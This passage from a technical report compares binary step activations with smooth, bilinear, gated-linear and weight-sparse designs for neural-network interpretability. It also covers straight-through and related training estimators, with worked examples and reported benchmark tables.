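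A soft value can carry legitimate information about uncertainty. If a bird is partly hidden, a probability of 0.6 for "black wings" lets the rest of the model take that uncertainty into account. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a way to keep this information with hard values by predicting each concept many times with random changes to the network, rounding every prediction, and averaging the results. A concept that is on in seven of ten runs gets a value of 0.7. This improved accuracy on artificial data where knowing the uncertainty helps. On data whose concepts reveal nothing about the label, accuracy stayed near 50 percent, while the ordinary soft model did much better than it should have.

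According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Havasi and colleagues proposed two ways in 2022 to recover the accuracy that hard concepts lose. One adds a separate channel of on/off units for information that the named concepts lack. The other predicts the concepts one after another, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that the extra channel improves accuracy but reduces interpretability. The channel also makes correcting a concept by hand less useful, because the model can rely on the channel instead.

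*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares several of these designs:

| Model | Birds (CUB) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 67.5% | 69.6% | 39.3% |
| Hard | 67.3% | 68.8% | 38.0% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 69.2% | 68.9% | not reported |
| Hard, with latent classes | 72.4% | 71.5% | 40.0% |

The figures for the third model come from an earlier paper. The fourth model assigns each image a probability of belonging to each of several hidden groups, which have their own typical combinations of concepts. One group consists of all-black birds from several families. The model then averages its predictions over many random on/off versions of the concepts.

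Hard values lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points here, and better modeling of how concepts occur together more than made up for that loss. The fourth model still uses graded information, because its probabilities determine how often each concept is on in the random versions. But the part of the model that predicts the label receives only zeros and ones, which makes it harder for a value such as 0.63 to take on a hidden meaning.

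On/off concepts are also easier to correct. A person who sees that the model has missed a bird's black wings can change 0 to 1. With an arbitrary continuous score, it is less clear what number to enter. After a person corrected the five most uncertain concepts for each bird, the latent-class model was 96.9 percent accurate, compared with 76.8 percent for the ordinary hard model.

### Concepts that a network chooses for itself

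Naming concepts in advance takes a lot of work, and the list may omit something the model needs. Park and colleagues instead let the network learn its own on/off units in its last hidden layer, then use a language model to name them. They call this an implicit concept bottleneck model. The units use a smooth function that closely resembles a step during training, and a true step afterwards.

The table shows results for three kinds of image network with and without this binary layer, averaged over five runs. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, and Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

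| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, binary layer | 94.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| ResNet, original | 94.6% | 80.0% | 74.5% | 72.1% |
| WideResNet, binary layer | 96.1% | 79.5% | 77.3% | 85.4% |
| WideResNet, original | 95.7% | 78.2% | 77.5% | 85.7% |
| Vision transformer, binary layer | 96.6% | 89.0% | 88.5% | 86.6% |
| Vision transformer, original | 96.7% | 88.6% | 87.1% | 86.7% |

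The binary version does better in seven of the twelve comparisons and is never more than 0.3 points behind. Rounding the activations of an ordinary WideResNet lowered its score by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on CIFAR-100. So ordinary classifiers use the strength of activations in their last hidden layer, but a network trained with nearly binary values can perform about as well without it.

But only this one layer is binary. All the earlier layers keep their continuous activations, and they do most of the processing that turns pixels into a form a simple output layer can classify. So the result doesn't show that a network can do without activation strengths in every layer, and a reader who wants to know why a binary unit switched on still has to interpret continuous layers.

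Park and colleagues also wanted each unit to be consistent within a class. For photographs of deer, most units in their binary network were either nearly always on or nearly always off, while an ordinary network rounded afterwards was much less consistent. Averaged over units, the class of an image predicted a unit's state in the binary network with 96.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 84.6 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.4 and 70.8 percent in the rounded network.

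This consistency is weak evidence that a unit stands for a concept. About half of the consistent units were on for deer. If other classes are similar, a typical unit is on for about half of the classes. The same was true of the units in the three-unit code for eight topics, which were perfectly consistent but had no single meaning.

To name a unit, Park and colleagues gave GPT-5 a list of the classes that switch the unit on and a list of those that don't, and asked what distinguishes the two. They gave it no images. In the bird network, GPT-5 described one unit as separating woodland birds that feed on land from water birds and aerial hunters. The photographs that Park and colleagues show for this unit fit the description well. GPT-5 gave other units names such as "Bill Morphology" and "Visual Plumage Pigmentation".

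But a capable language model can probably find some difference between any two lists of birds. A useful control would be to split the species at random and check whether the resulting names sound just as convincing. Another would be to hide some species during naming, then ask a second model to use the name to predict which list each belongs to. The explanations for one unit already look inconsistent. GPT-5 named it for how birds use their bills to get food, but Park and colleagues say it is off for Bewick's wren, a small songbird, because the wren prefers dense, brushy habitats.

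They use the names to explain why the network misclassified one photograph of this wren. Of the five units with the largest weights for the species, four were in the opposite state from usual, as if the bird had a stout bill, yellow plumage and a home in open grassland. But the absolute values of these four weights add up to only 0.36, so flipping all four units lowers the wren's score by at most 0.36. If another species' score stayed the same, the wren's odds against it would fall by a factor of at most about 1.4. The flips also affect the other scores, but the mistake probably involved many more units than the explanation mentions.

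Park and colleagues do not report a causal test of the units' names. One could switch the "woodland" unit off by hand and check whether the predictions shift towards water birds in general. This would show whether the unit affects the predictions in the way its name suggests, and it would take little compute because the output layer is a weighted sum.

### Quantities that come in degrees

Whether an image shows a four has a yes/no answer, but the angle of an edge, the size of an object and a model's confidence do not. On/off units can still represent such quantities as precisely as one likes if there are enough of them. Suppose a network has to represent an angle to within 5 degrees, so it must distinguish 36 arcs of 10 degrees each:

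| Arrangement | Units | Units on at once | What one unit means |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for each arc | 36 | 1 | "Between 40° and 50°" |
| Each unit covers half the circle | 18 | 0 to 18 | "Between 40° and 220°" |
| Arcs numbered in binary | 6 | 0 to 5 | Often a scattered set of arcs |
| Continuous outputs from −1 to 1 | 2 | usually both | The cosine or the sine of the angle |

The first two arrangements need twice as many units to halve the error, and the third needs one more unit. The two continuous units can already represent any angle. They give the horizontal and vertical parts of the direction, so they are also easy to describe, but only if the reader takes their strengths into account.

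The 36 single-arc units have the clearest individual names. But someone who finds them among thousands of other features may not realize that they belong together, or that "between 40° and 50°" is next to "between 50° and 60°". That person could label every unit perfectly and still miss that together they describe a single quantity, the angle.

Binary units can most naturally represent a size or number as a set of "at least" units, like those for levels of sentiment. Representing a length between 0 and 100 centimetres to within 1 centimetre takes 50 levels, which requires 49 units. If all levels are equally common, about 25 of these units are on at a time, on average. If a top-k rule allowed 32 active features, only about 7 would be left for everything else.

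These units are less complicated than their number suggests, because each can be on only if the one below it is on. Together they carry log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss the same structure in pairs of features such as "animal" and "bird", where the second can be active only if the first is. They show that nesting features this way shortens the description in bits but never helps an SAE whose training rewards it only for having few active features. Ordinary sparsity penalties therefore discourage one of the most readable ways to represent a graded quantity with on/off units.

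Alternatively, a dictionary could mix binary and continuous features, depending on the concept. "Inside a Python docstring" could be binary, and "distance from the start of the sentence" continuous. Researchers could test one feature at a time by replacing its strength, wherever it is active, with its average strength when active. If the model's predictions hardly change, the feature can be binary.

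The continuous features would need better descriptions than they usually get. Readers can't work out what an activation of 3 means from a label such as "sentence position", but they can from "about ten words per unit of activation". Researchers can test such a description by asking a language model to use it to predict the activation's strength on new text.

A mixed dictionary could also have the problem that critics see in the extra channel of Havasi and colleagues. If training can put information wherever it reduces the error, the continuous features may encode whatever the binary ones cannot. One could check for this by comparing words at the same position in sentences on different topics. If the strength of the "sentence position" feature varied with the topic, the feature would be carrying information that its description leaves out.

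## The case for smooth and linear units

Some researchers keep activation strengths, which the argument for on/off units treats as a problem, and try to make networks readable in other ways. They use linear operations, which can be split into parts and added back together, or sparse connections, which leave less to read. They also rely on derivatives, which measure how a small change in one unit would affect the output. An on/off unit can have sparse connections, but it isn't linear and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. If readability depends on linearity or derivatives, switching to on/off units makes a network harder to understand.

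### Multiplying instead of switching

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) starts from a problem with ReLU layers. A ReLU multiplies each weighted sum by 1 if the sum is positive and by 0 otherwise. To explain the layer's output, we need to explain this pattern of ones and zeros, which the polytope view uses as a code. But all the input features jointly determine whether a unit is on, and Sharkey sees no general way to find the pattern except by running the layer, which makes the explanation circular. The objection applies equally to a layer of step units, because its output is itself a pattern of ones and zeros.

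A bilinear layer replaces the multiplier of 0 or 1 with a second weighted sum. Each hidden unit computes

g(x) = (w · x)(v · x)

where w and v are two lists of weights, and the layer's outputs are weighted sums of these products. If the input is a sum of features, one can multiply out the brackets and get a sum of terms that each involve at most two features. With ten active features there are 55 such terms, and a reader can study them one at a time. Nobody can split up a ReLU layer in this way, because each feature's effect may depend on all the others at once.

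Here is a layer with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = (x₁ + 2x₂)(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = (x₁ − 2x₂)(x₁ − x₂)

y = (h₁ − h₂) / 6

Neither hidden unit has an obvious meaning. But h₁ multiplies out to x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂², and h₂ to x₁² − 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂², so y = x₁x₂. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the layer computes x₁ AND x₂.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) do this for layers with hundreds of inputs. They choose an output and collect the coefficients of all the pairs in a symmetric matrix Q, so that y = xᵀQx. An eigenvalue decomposition then rewrites y as a weighted sum of squares:

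y = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector v is a pattern of inputs, at right angles to the other eigenvectors, and its eigenvalue λ measures how much that pattern matters. In the example, Q has zeros on its diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, which gives y = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²:

| x₁ | x₂ | ¼(x₁ + x₂)² | −¼(x₁ − x₂)² | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
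| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The two terms cancel when only one input is present. This calculation needs the weights but no data, and it reproduces the layer exactly. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a reader can ignore the rest.

### What the eigenvectors showed

Pearce and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear network on handwritten digits. For each digit, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit five, the two most important positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percent.

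The eigenvectors also showed a weakness in a network trained without added noise. Some of them put weight on pixels at the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to construct a pattern of edge pixels that made the network misclassify images. They did not need to run the network or optimize the pattern to construct it.

In a six-layer language model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that works much like the two-input example, though they say they cherry-picked it. One SAE feature makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It becomes active when a negation such as "not" occurs together with a feature for negative sentiment. Its matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel. Adding the negation strengthens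 the positive eigenvector's effect. Values computed from the two eigenvectors correlate at 0.66 with the feature's actual activation.

They also tested many SAE features in three language models, on inputs where the features were active. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75. But this simple structure depends heavily on which features the SAE learns, as well as on the layer. In a separate test, training an SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the SAE's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

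Bilinear layers perform almost as well as gated layers with an activation function, at least in small models. After the same number of passes through the data, a bilinear model had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.332 with ReGLU and 1.321 with SwiGLU. After the same training time, the three losses were within 0.001 of each other. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing the activation function from its gates, which raised its loss by about 0.05.

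But the method needs a meaningful output to decompose. In a one-layer digit classifier, each digit is such an output. Deeper layers need SAE features, which again means choosing between binary and continuous features. An eigenvector also isn't guaranteed to be monosemantic, and because its contribution is squared, it responds equally to a pattern and its exact opposite. Stacking layers makes the formula longer, since two bilinear layers in a row multiply up to four features together, and three multiply up to eight.

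A bilinear layer can also be partly discrete. Sharkey suggests rounding one of its two weighted sums to a few levels, which would limit how much superposition the layer can use.

### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, combines an on/off choice with linear units. The layer, called sgatlin, replaces the MLP block in each layer of a transformer:

1. A gate gives every available neuron a score and applies the top-k rule to keep the eight highest.
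2. Each selected neuron computes a weighted sum of the input, with no activation function.
3. The layer multiplies each sum by the neuron's score, uses the result to scale the neuron's output vector, and adds the eight vectors together.

For example, a selected neuron with a score of 0.5 and a weighted sum of −3 contributes −1.5 times its output vector. A ReLU would have set that neuron to zero. (The full layer runs several such groups of eight in parallel.)

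To limit the gate's computation, Schug in effect arranges the neurons in a grid and scores only its rows and columns, so a million neurons need 2,000 scores. In the largest models, each token uses less than 0.1 percent of the layer's parameters.

The layer is linear when the scores are fixed, so a reader can analyse it with ordinary matrix methods. But the scores depend on the input, and the design is partly discrete because the gate switches each neuron on or off. While the same eight neurons stay selected, each one multiplies two weighted sums, as a bilinear unit does. When the selection changes, so does the layer's formula, and explaining why the gate selects those eight neurons raises Sharkey's question about the ReLU pattern again.

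Schug trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and compared sgatlin with two ordinary MLP designs and two mixture-of-experts designs, which also use only some of their parameters for each token. With the same amount of computation, sgatlin had competitive or better perplexity at each of four budgets. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. Schug then added activation functions to the selected neurons in a 1.2-billion-parameter model:

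| Activation function on the selected neurons | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 18.19 |
| Swish (the same as SiLU) | 20.64 |
| GELU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

Choosing which neurons to use evidently provides enough nonlinearity for this layer. Schug did not try a step function on the neurons. The comparison also measures computation in arithmetic operations, and current chips perform dense operations much faster than sparse ones, so equal computation does not mean equal training time.

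To test whether the layer is interpretable, Schug trained a four-layer model on children's stories and recorded which neurons the gate selected for each token, and with what scores. Tokens with similar selections often had related meanings. The closest matches for "dog" included other animals, and those for the name "Max" included other names. But even the closest matches for "wore" were not very similar in their selections, and they had no clear connection to the word.

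Schug also tested whether the selections affect predictions. The model had learned facts such as "The turtle was slow". Replacing the scores for one noun with those for another shifted the prediction only moderately towards the second noun's adjective. Replacing them at the noun had more effect than replacing them at the last word before the adjective.

This shows that similar groups of neurons do similar things, but Schug did not describe individual neurons or check whether they are monosemantic. The similarity measure used the strength of each score as well as the on/off choices. Repeating the analysis with every selected score set to 1 would show whether the on/off choices alone produce the same result.

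### Ordinary neurons may be sparse enough

Changing the activation function may be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an existing language model with gated, continuous units. A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. The task here was to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" rather than "is".

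Each circuit was tested in two ways. The model should still prefer the right verb when every unit outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation, and the preference should disappear when the units inside the circuit are fixed instead. About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, about as few as with SAE features.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers measured the MLP block's output, where the weights have mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from these outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from individual neurons. Arora and colleagues think this is because the activation function makes features more likely to line up with neurons. On this view, a smooth activation function already provides this benefit.

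They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. From 257 important neurons, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's answer. For most of the 50 such questions, changing a single neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

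Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The neurons in a small circuit also aren't necessarily monosemantic, since a neuron that matters for verb agreement can also matter for several unrelated tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that descriptions of neurons were less accurate across the full range of activations.

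### Fewer connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI models with GELU units that are trained to predict Python code. Most of their weights are zero, and in the sparsest models only about one in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also force three quarters of the activations to zero, so these models differ from ordinary ones in their activations as well as their weights.

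They wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. On average, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes (neurons or other single values) and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

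Another circuit uses activation strength to determine whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a higher average means deeper nesting. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute this average, since two open brackets give 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. They predicted that the model would then close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. In this case, the researchers could interpret a graded activation well enough to predict an error.

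They also tested whether the circuits need graded values by replacing the value at every node with one of two levels, chosen to preserve performance, and measuring the loss on each task. This often worked, although the results were noisy. Adding zero weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits easier to binarize. Reducing the number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but harder to binarize. There may therefore be a trade-off between sparse connections and on/off units. Some nodes that couldn't be binarized were still understandable. One had three levels, for text outside a list, in a list or in a nested list, and the values of others rose steadily as the text got longer.

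*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model.

But a small circuit can misrepresent how the full model works. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 percent accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. In other circuits, removing the rest of the network changed what nodes responded to. The replication attributes these problems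 to the search method, not to sparse training. One commenter suspected that circuits of ordinary neurons have the same problem but had not checked.

Training and running a weight-sparse model also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect such models to match the best models. Their results still suggest that the number of connections has a large effect on readability even when the units are smooth. Nobody has trained a weight-sparse model with step units for comparison.

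### Explanations that need a slope

Many explanation methods measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. In an image classifier, the gradient gives this measurement for every pixel, and a saliency map displays the values as a picture. Software computes the gradient by multiplying the slopes along each path from a pixel to the output and adding the products.

A step unit has zero slope everywhere except at its threshold, so gradients can't pass through it. For example, the unit z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 has z = 0.2 at the inputs (1, 0.8). With a ReLU, the output has a slope of 2 in x₁ and −1 in x₂. With a step, the output is 1 and stays at 1 after any small change to the inputs, so both slopes are zero. If the whole first layer consists of step units, the saliency map is blank. The blank map is accurate, because tiny changes to the image have no effect on the output, but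 it doesn't help explain the prediction.

ReLU networks have gradients, but these can be unstable. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed photographs almost imperceptibly, so that the network's classification stayed the same but the explanation became whatever they wanted. For example, they could give a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat. The attack worked on all six explanation methods they tested.

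They traced the problem to the kink in the ReLU, where the slope suddenly changes from 0 to 1. Their remedy was to replace the ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus when computing the explanation:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β

A larger β makes the curve more like a ReLU. The table shows how much the slope changes around z = 0:

| Function | Slope at z = −0.1 | Slope at z = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
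| ReLU | 0 | 1 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, between two inputs with the same output, the direction of the gradient can change by at most a constant times β times the distance between them, measured along the surface of equal output. A smaller β therefore reduces the maximum possible manipulation. In their experiments, a β of about 1 largely restored the original explanations. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, worked about as well but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one.

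SmoothGrad wouldn't help with step units, because it would be averaging gradients that are all zero. One would have to average the outputs over random noise first and then take the slope. If a unit switches on in 55 percent of noisy runs, a slightly larger input might raise that to 57 percent, which gives a slope. The explanation would then describe a smoothed version of the network rather than the network itself. The softplus explanation of a ReLU network has the same limitation.

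More recent work on language models also uses slopes that differ from the true ones. To find circuits in these models, Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats part of each activation function as a constant. SiLU, for example, multiplies z by sigmoid(z). At z = 1, its true slope is 0.93, but RelP holds the sigmoid fixed and uses 0.73. RelP found smaller circuits of neurons than integrated gradients, a standard method that averages true slopes over several steps, and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

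Some methods for turning a network into a formula also depend on derivatives. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, assumes that a neuron computes a simple quantity g but outputs a distorted version of it. Suppose g = x₁² + x₂² and the neuron outputs g³. At the point (3, 4), the gradient of g is (6, 8) and the gradient of g³ is (11,250, 15,000). Both point in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Wetzel's software searches for a short formula whose gradients point the same way as the neuron's at every data point, so it can find g without knowing the distortion.

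A network with step units in its hidden layers has no gradient direction to match. Wetzel also recommends avoiding ReLUs, which cause errors near the kink, and sigmoids, which caused numerical problems. Wetzel prefers ELU, which equals z above zero and eᶻ − 1 below it. Other methods don't need gradients. Zhang and colleagues found formulas by matching outputs, and a small step network can be converted exactly into logic. Wetzel objects that a formula can match a network's outputs without using the same features.

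### Flipping units instead

Instead of taking a derivative, one can simply switch an on/off unit to its other state, rerun the rest of the network and see how the output changes. In the house-price model, switching off the condition about bedrooms lowers the price by $36,000. This is the exact effect of the unit's only possible change, whereas a gradient approximates the effect of a large change.

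In a large network, flipping every unit takes a lot of computation. Gemma 2 2B, a fairly small language model, has 239,616 MLP neurons (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). If these were step units, testing each one at a single token would take as many runs, although each run could start from the flipped unit's layer. Testing every pair would take about 28.7 billion runs. A gradient method can score all the neurons at every token in one backward pass.

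Flipping pairs and larger groups of units matters because networks can have backups. If 13 of 21 units vote yes and the majority decides, it takes three flips to change the result, so single flips would suggest that none of the units matters. Gradients have the same problem here because the final decision is itself a step.

Researchers could use less compute by choosing which units to flip with an artificial slope. In a similar method for finding circuits, Gao and colleagues give each node an on/off switch, which is a step function, and use the slope of a sigmoid to decide which switches to turn off. Their method found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their gradients. Researchers could rank the units in a step network in a similar way, then flip the highest-ranked ones, alone and in groups, to measure their true effects. The ranking would depend on the chosen slope, so they would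 also need to flip a random sample of low-ranked units to estimate how many important ones it missed.

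## Training step activations, and their cost in accuracy and size

Researchers usually need an artificial slope even to train a network of step units. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Software calculates these effects in a backward pass, which multiplies slopes just as it does for a saliency map.

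A step function's slope is zero everywhere except at its threshold, so gradient descent never changes the weights before a step unit. Leblanc and Germain's greedy algorithm avoids this problem, but larger networks need gradients or a substitute for them.

### One backward pass through a step unit

The unit from the start of this report computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. For the inputs (1, 0.8), z is 0.2 and a step unit outputs 1. Suppose the correct output is 0, so the squared error is 1. The straight-through estimator keeps this output but pretends, in the backward pass, that the step has a slope of 1:

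| Slope | True gradient | Straight-through |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with respect to the output | 2 | 2 |
| Output with respect to z | 0 | 1 |
| Loss with respect to the first weight (input 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Loss with respect to the second weight (input 0.8) | 0 | 1.6 |
| Loss with respect to the bias | 0 | 2 |

With the true gradient, the unit never corrects its output. With the straight-through estimator and a learning rate of 0.01, the first update lowers the first weight to 1.98, the second to −1.016 and the bias to −1.02, which lowers z from 0.2 to about 0.147. The output and the loss both stay at 1 through the first three updates. The fourth lowers z to −0.011, so the output and the loss both drop to 0.

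Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the method in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. Many later versions replace the constant slope of 1 with the slope of a smooth curve. Baluja, for example, used the slope of tanh.

The backward pass now uses the slopes of a different function from the one the network computes. In the example, each update should lower the loss by about 0.1 according to the made-up slopes, but the first three updates do nothing and the fourth removes the whole error. This mismatch is harmless here because the unit moves in the right direction.

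The straight-through estimator can also push a unit in the wrong direction. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the unit's output and 0.6, a value a step unit cannot produce. The loss is 0.16 when the unit is on (output 1) and 0.36 when it is off (output 0), so the unit should stay on. But the slope of the loss at an output of 1 is 0.8, so the estimator lowers z until the unit switches off. The slope is then −1.2, so training raises z until the unit switches on again. The unit keeps switching instead of settling on the better state.

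Theory partly explains why the method nevertheless works. The loss on a single example jumps as the weights change, but the average loss over very many examples changes smoothly, because a small change in the weights flips the unit for only a small share of them. In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) proved for the networks they analysed that a well-chosen straight-through gradient gives a direction that lowers this average loss.

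The errors add up in deeper networks. *BinaryDuo* (2020) compares straight-through gradients with estimates obtained by changing weights and measuring the loss. The two agreed much less in networks with binary activations than in networks with more precise activations, and they agreed less in layers farther from the output. Using more elaborate made-up slopes for the step function did not help, but allowing each activation three or four levels did.

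### Units that switch at random

Another approach makes the unit random, so that it switches on with probability sigmoid(z). At z = 0.2 this probability is 0.55. In the first example the loss is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the average loss is 0.55, and its slope with respect to z is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. Bengio and colleagues proved that one can estimate this slope from single trials with no systematic error:

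estimate = (h − sigmoid(z)) × L

h is the unit's output, 0 or 1, and L is the loss. The estimate is 0.45 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and its average is 0.25.

Single estimates can vary widely. Adding 10 to both losses doesn't change how much better it is for the unit to be off, but the estimate is now 4.95 when the unit is on and −5.5 when it is off. The average is still 0.25, but finding it to within half its size would take more than 1,000 trials. Subtracting a typical loss from L reduces this variation, but in a large network the random choices of all the other units also change L.

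By contrast, the straight-through estimator is biased but has low variance, according to *MuProp* (2015). The MuProp method combines an ordinary gradient with a correction that removes the bias, and clearly outperformed the straight-through estimator on some tasks.

Random noise may also provide a reasonable made-up slope. If we add noise to z before applying the threshold, the chance that the unit is on follows a smooth curve. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) shows that using the slope of such a curve approximates the true gradient of a noisy network. The curve should match the noise. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) reports that a popular but mismatched slope made the gradient estimates much less accurate.

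Gumbel-softmax methods add noise too, but they let the unit output values between 0 and 1 during training. With two states, the output is

sigmoid((z + noise) / τ)

where τ is a "temperature" and the noise is the difference between two draws from a Gumbel distribution. Suppose z plus the noise is 0.7. At τ = 1 the output is 0.67 and its slope is 0.22, so the unit can learn but is far from binary. At τ = 0.1 the output is 0.999 and its slope is 0.009, so the unit is nearly binary but learns slowly.

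### Steeper sigmoids

One can do without noise and train with a steep sigmoid, sigmoid(βz), then replace it with a true step afterwards. This leads to the same dilemma:

| β | Output at z = 0.2 | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| 22 | 0.99 | 5.5 | 0.000000006 |

A network with β = 1 is easy to train, but replacing its sigmoid with a step turns an output of 0.55 into 1, so the final network differs greatly from the trained one. With β = 22 the replacement changes little, but a unit with z = 1 practically stops learning because the sigmoid's slope there is close to zero. In a deep network the backward pass multiplies several of these small slopes together, which slows learning further.

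### The heavy-tailed activation

Park and colleagues designed a function to reduce this conflict, and used it for the binary concept layer described earlier. They call it the Heavy-Tailed Activation Function (HTAF):

HTAF(x) = sigmoid(α₁ × tanh(α₀x))

Its slope at zero is α₀α₁/4. For large positive or negative x, the slope shrinks in proportion to e^(−2α₀|x|), so α₀ alone determines how fast it shrinks. A small α₀ with a large α₁ therefore gives a steep centre and tails where the slope shrinks slowly. This works because tanh never exceeds 1, so the sigmoid's input never exceeds α₁ and the sigmoid cannot become completely flat.

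Park and colleagues compare HTAF, with α₀ = 1.5 and α₁ = 5, with a scaled sigmoid, with β = 7.5. Both have a slope of 1.875 at zero. Working out the slopes from the two formulas gives:

| x | HTAF slope | Scaled sigmoid slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.0041 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.00050 | 0.0000023 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.000025 | 0.0000000013 | 19,000 |

They then trained three kinds of image network with each method and used true steps for testing. In deep Heaviside networks, the hidden units are steps and the weights are ordinary numbers. In binary networks, the weights are binary too. Spiking networks run over several time steps, and each unit can send a spike or stay silent at each one. The accuracies are averages over five runs:

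| Network | Dataset | HTAF | Straight-through | Scaled sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| Spiking | CIFAR-100 | 66.9% | 63.9% | 66.2% |
| Binary | CIFAR-10 | 75.8% | 75.3% | 60.6% |
| Binary | CIFAR-100 | 46.1% | 45.2% | 31.3% |
| Deep Heaviside | CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 83.3% | 74.5% |
| Deep Heaviside | CIFAR-100 | 57.6% | 56.7% | 45.6% |

HTAF is clearly better than the scaled sigmoid except in the spiking networks. It beats the straight-through estimator by 5.3 points for the deep Heaviside network on CIFAR-10, but elsewhere it leads by 3 points or less, and in one case it is slightly behind. Other researchers have trained binary networks to over 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the binary networks in this comparison are relatively weak, and HTAF might help less in a better-tuned network.

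HTAF also does not eliminate vanishing gradients. In a test on a small dataset, gradients vanished with α₀ = 8 or 11 but not with α₀ = 2, although the slope at zero was the same for all three. In a network with five hidden layers, gradients vanished with HTAF but not with ReLU, and lowering α₀ did not reliably help. Very small values of α₀ made training unstable.

### How many steps a straight line takes

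Even with a perfect training method, step networks would have a limit that ReLU networks don't. Suppose a network must output its single input x, a number between 0 and 1, with an error of at most 0.01. One ReLU does this exactly, because ReLU(x) = x whenever x is not negative. A step network's output is constant between jumps, so it needs 50 levels and therefore 49 units, as in the earlier example of a length measured to within 1 centimetre.

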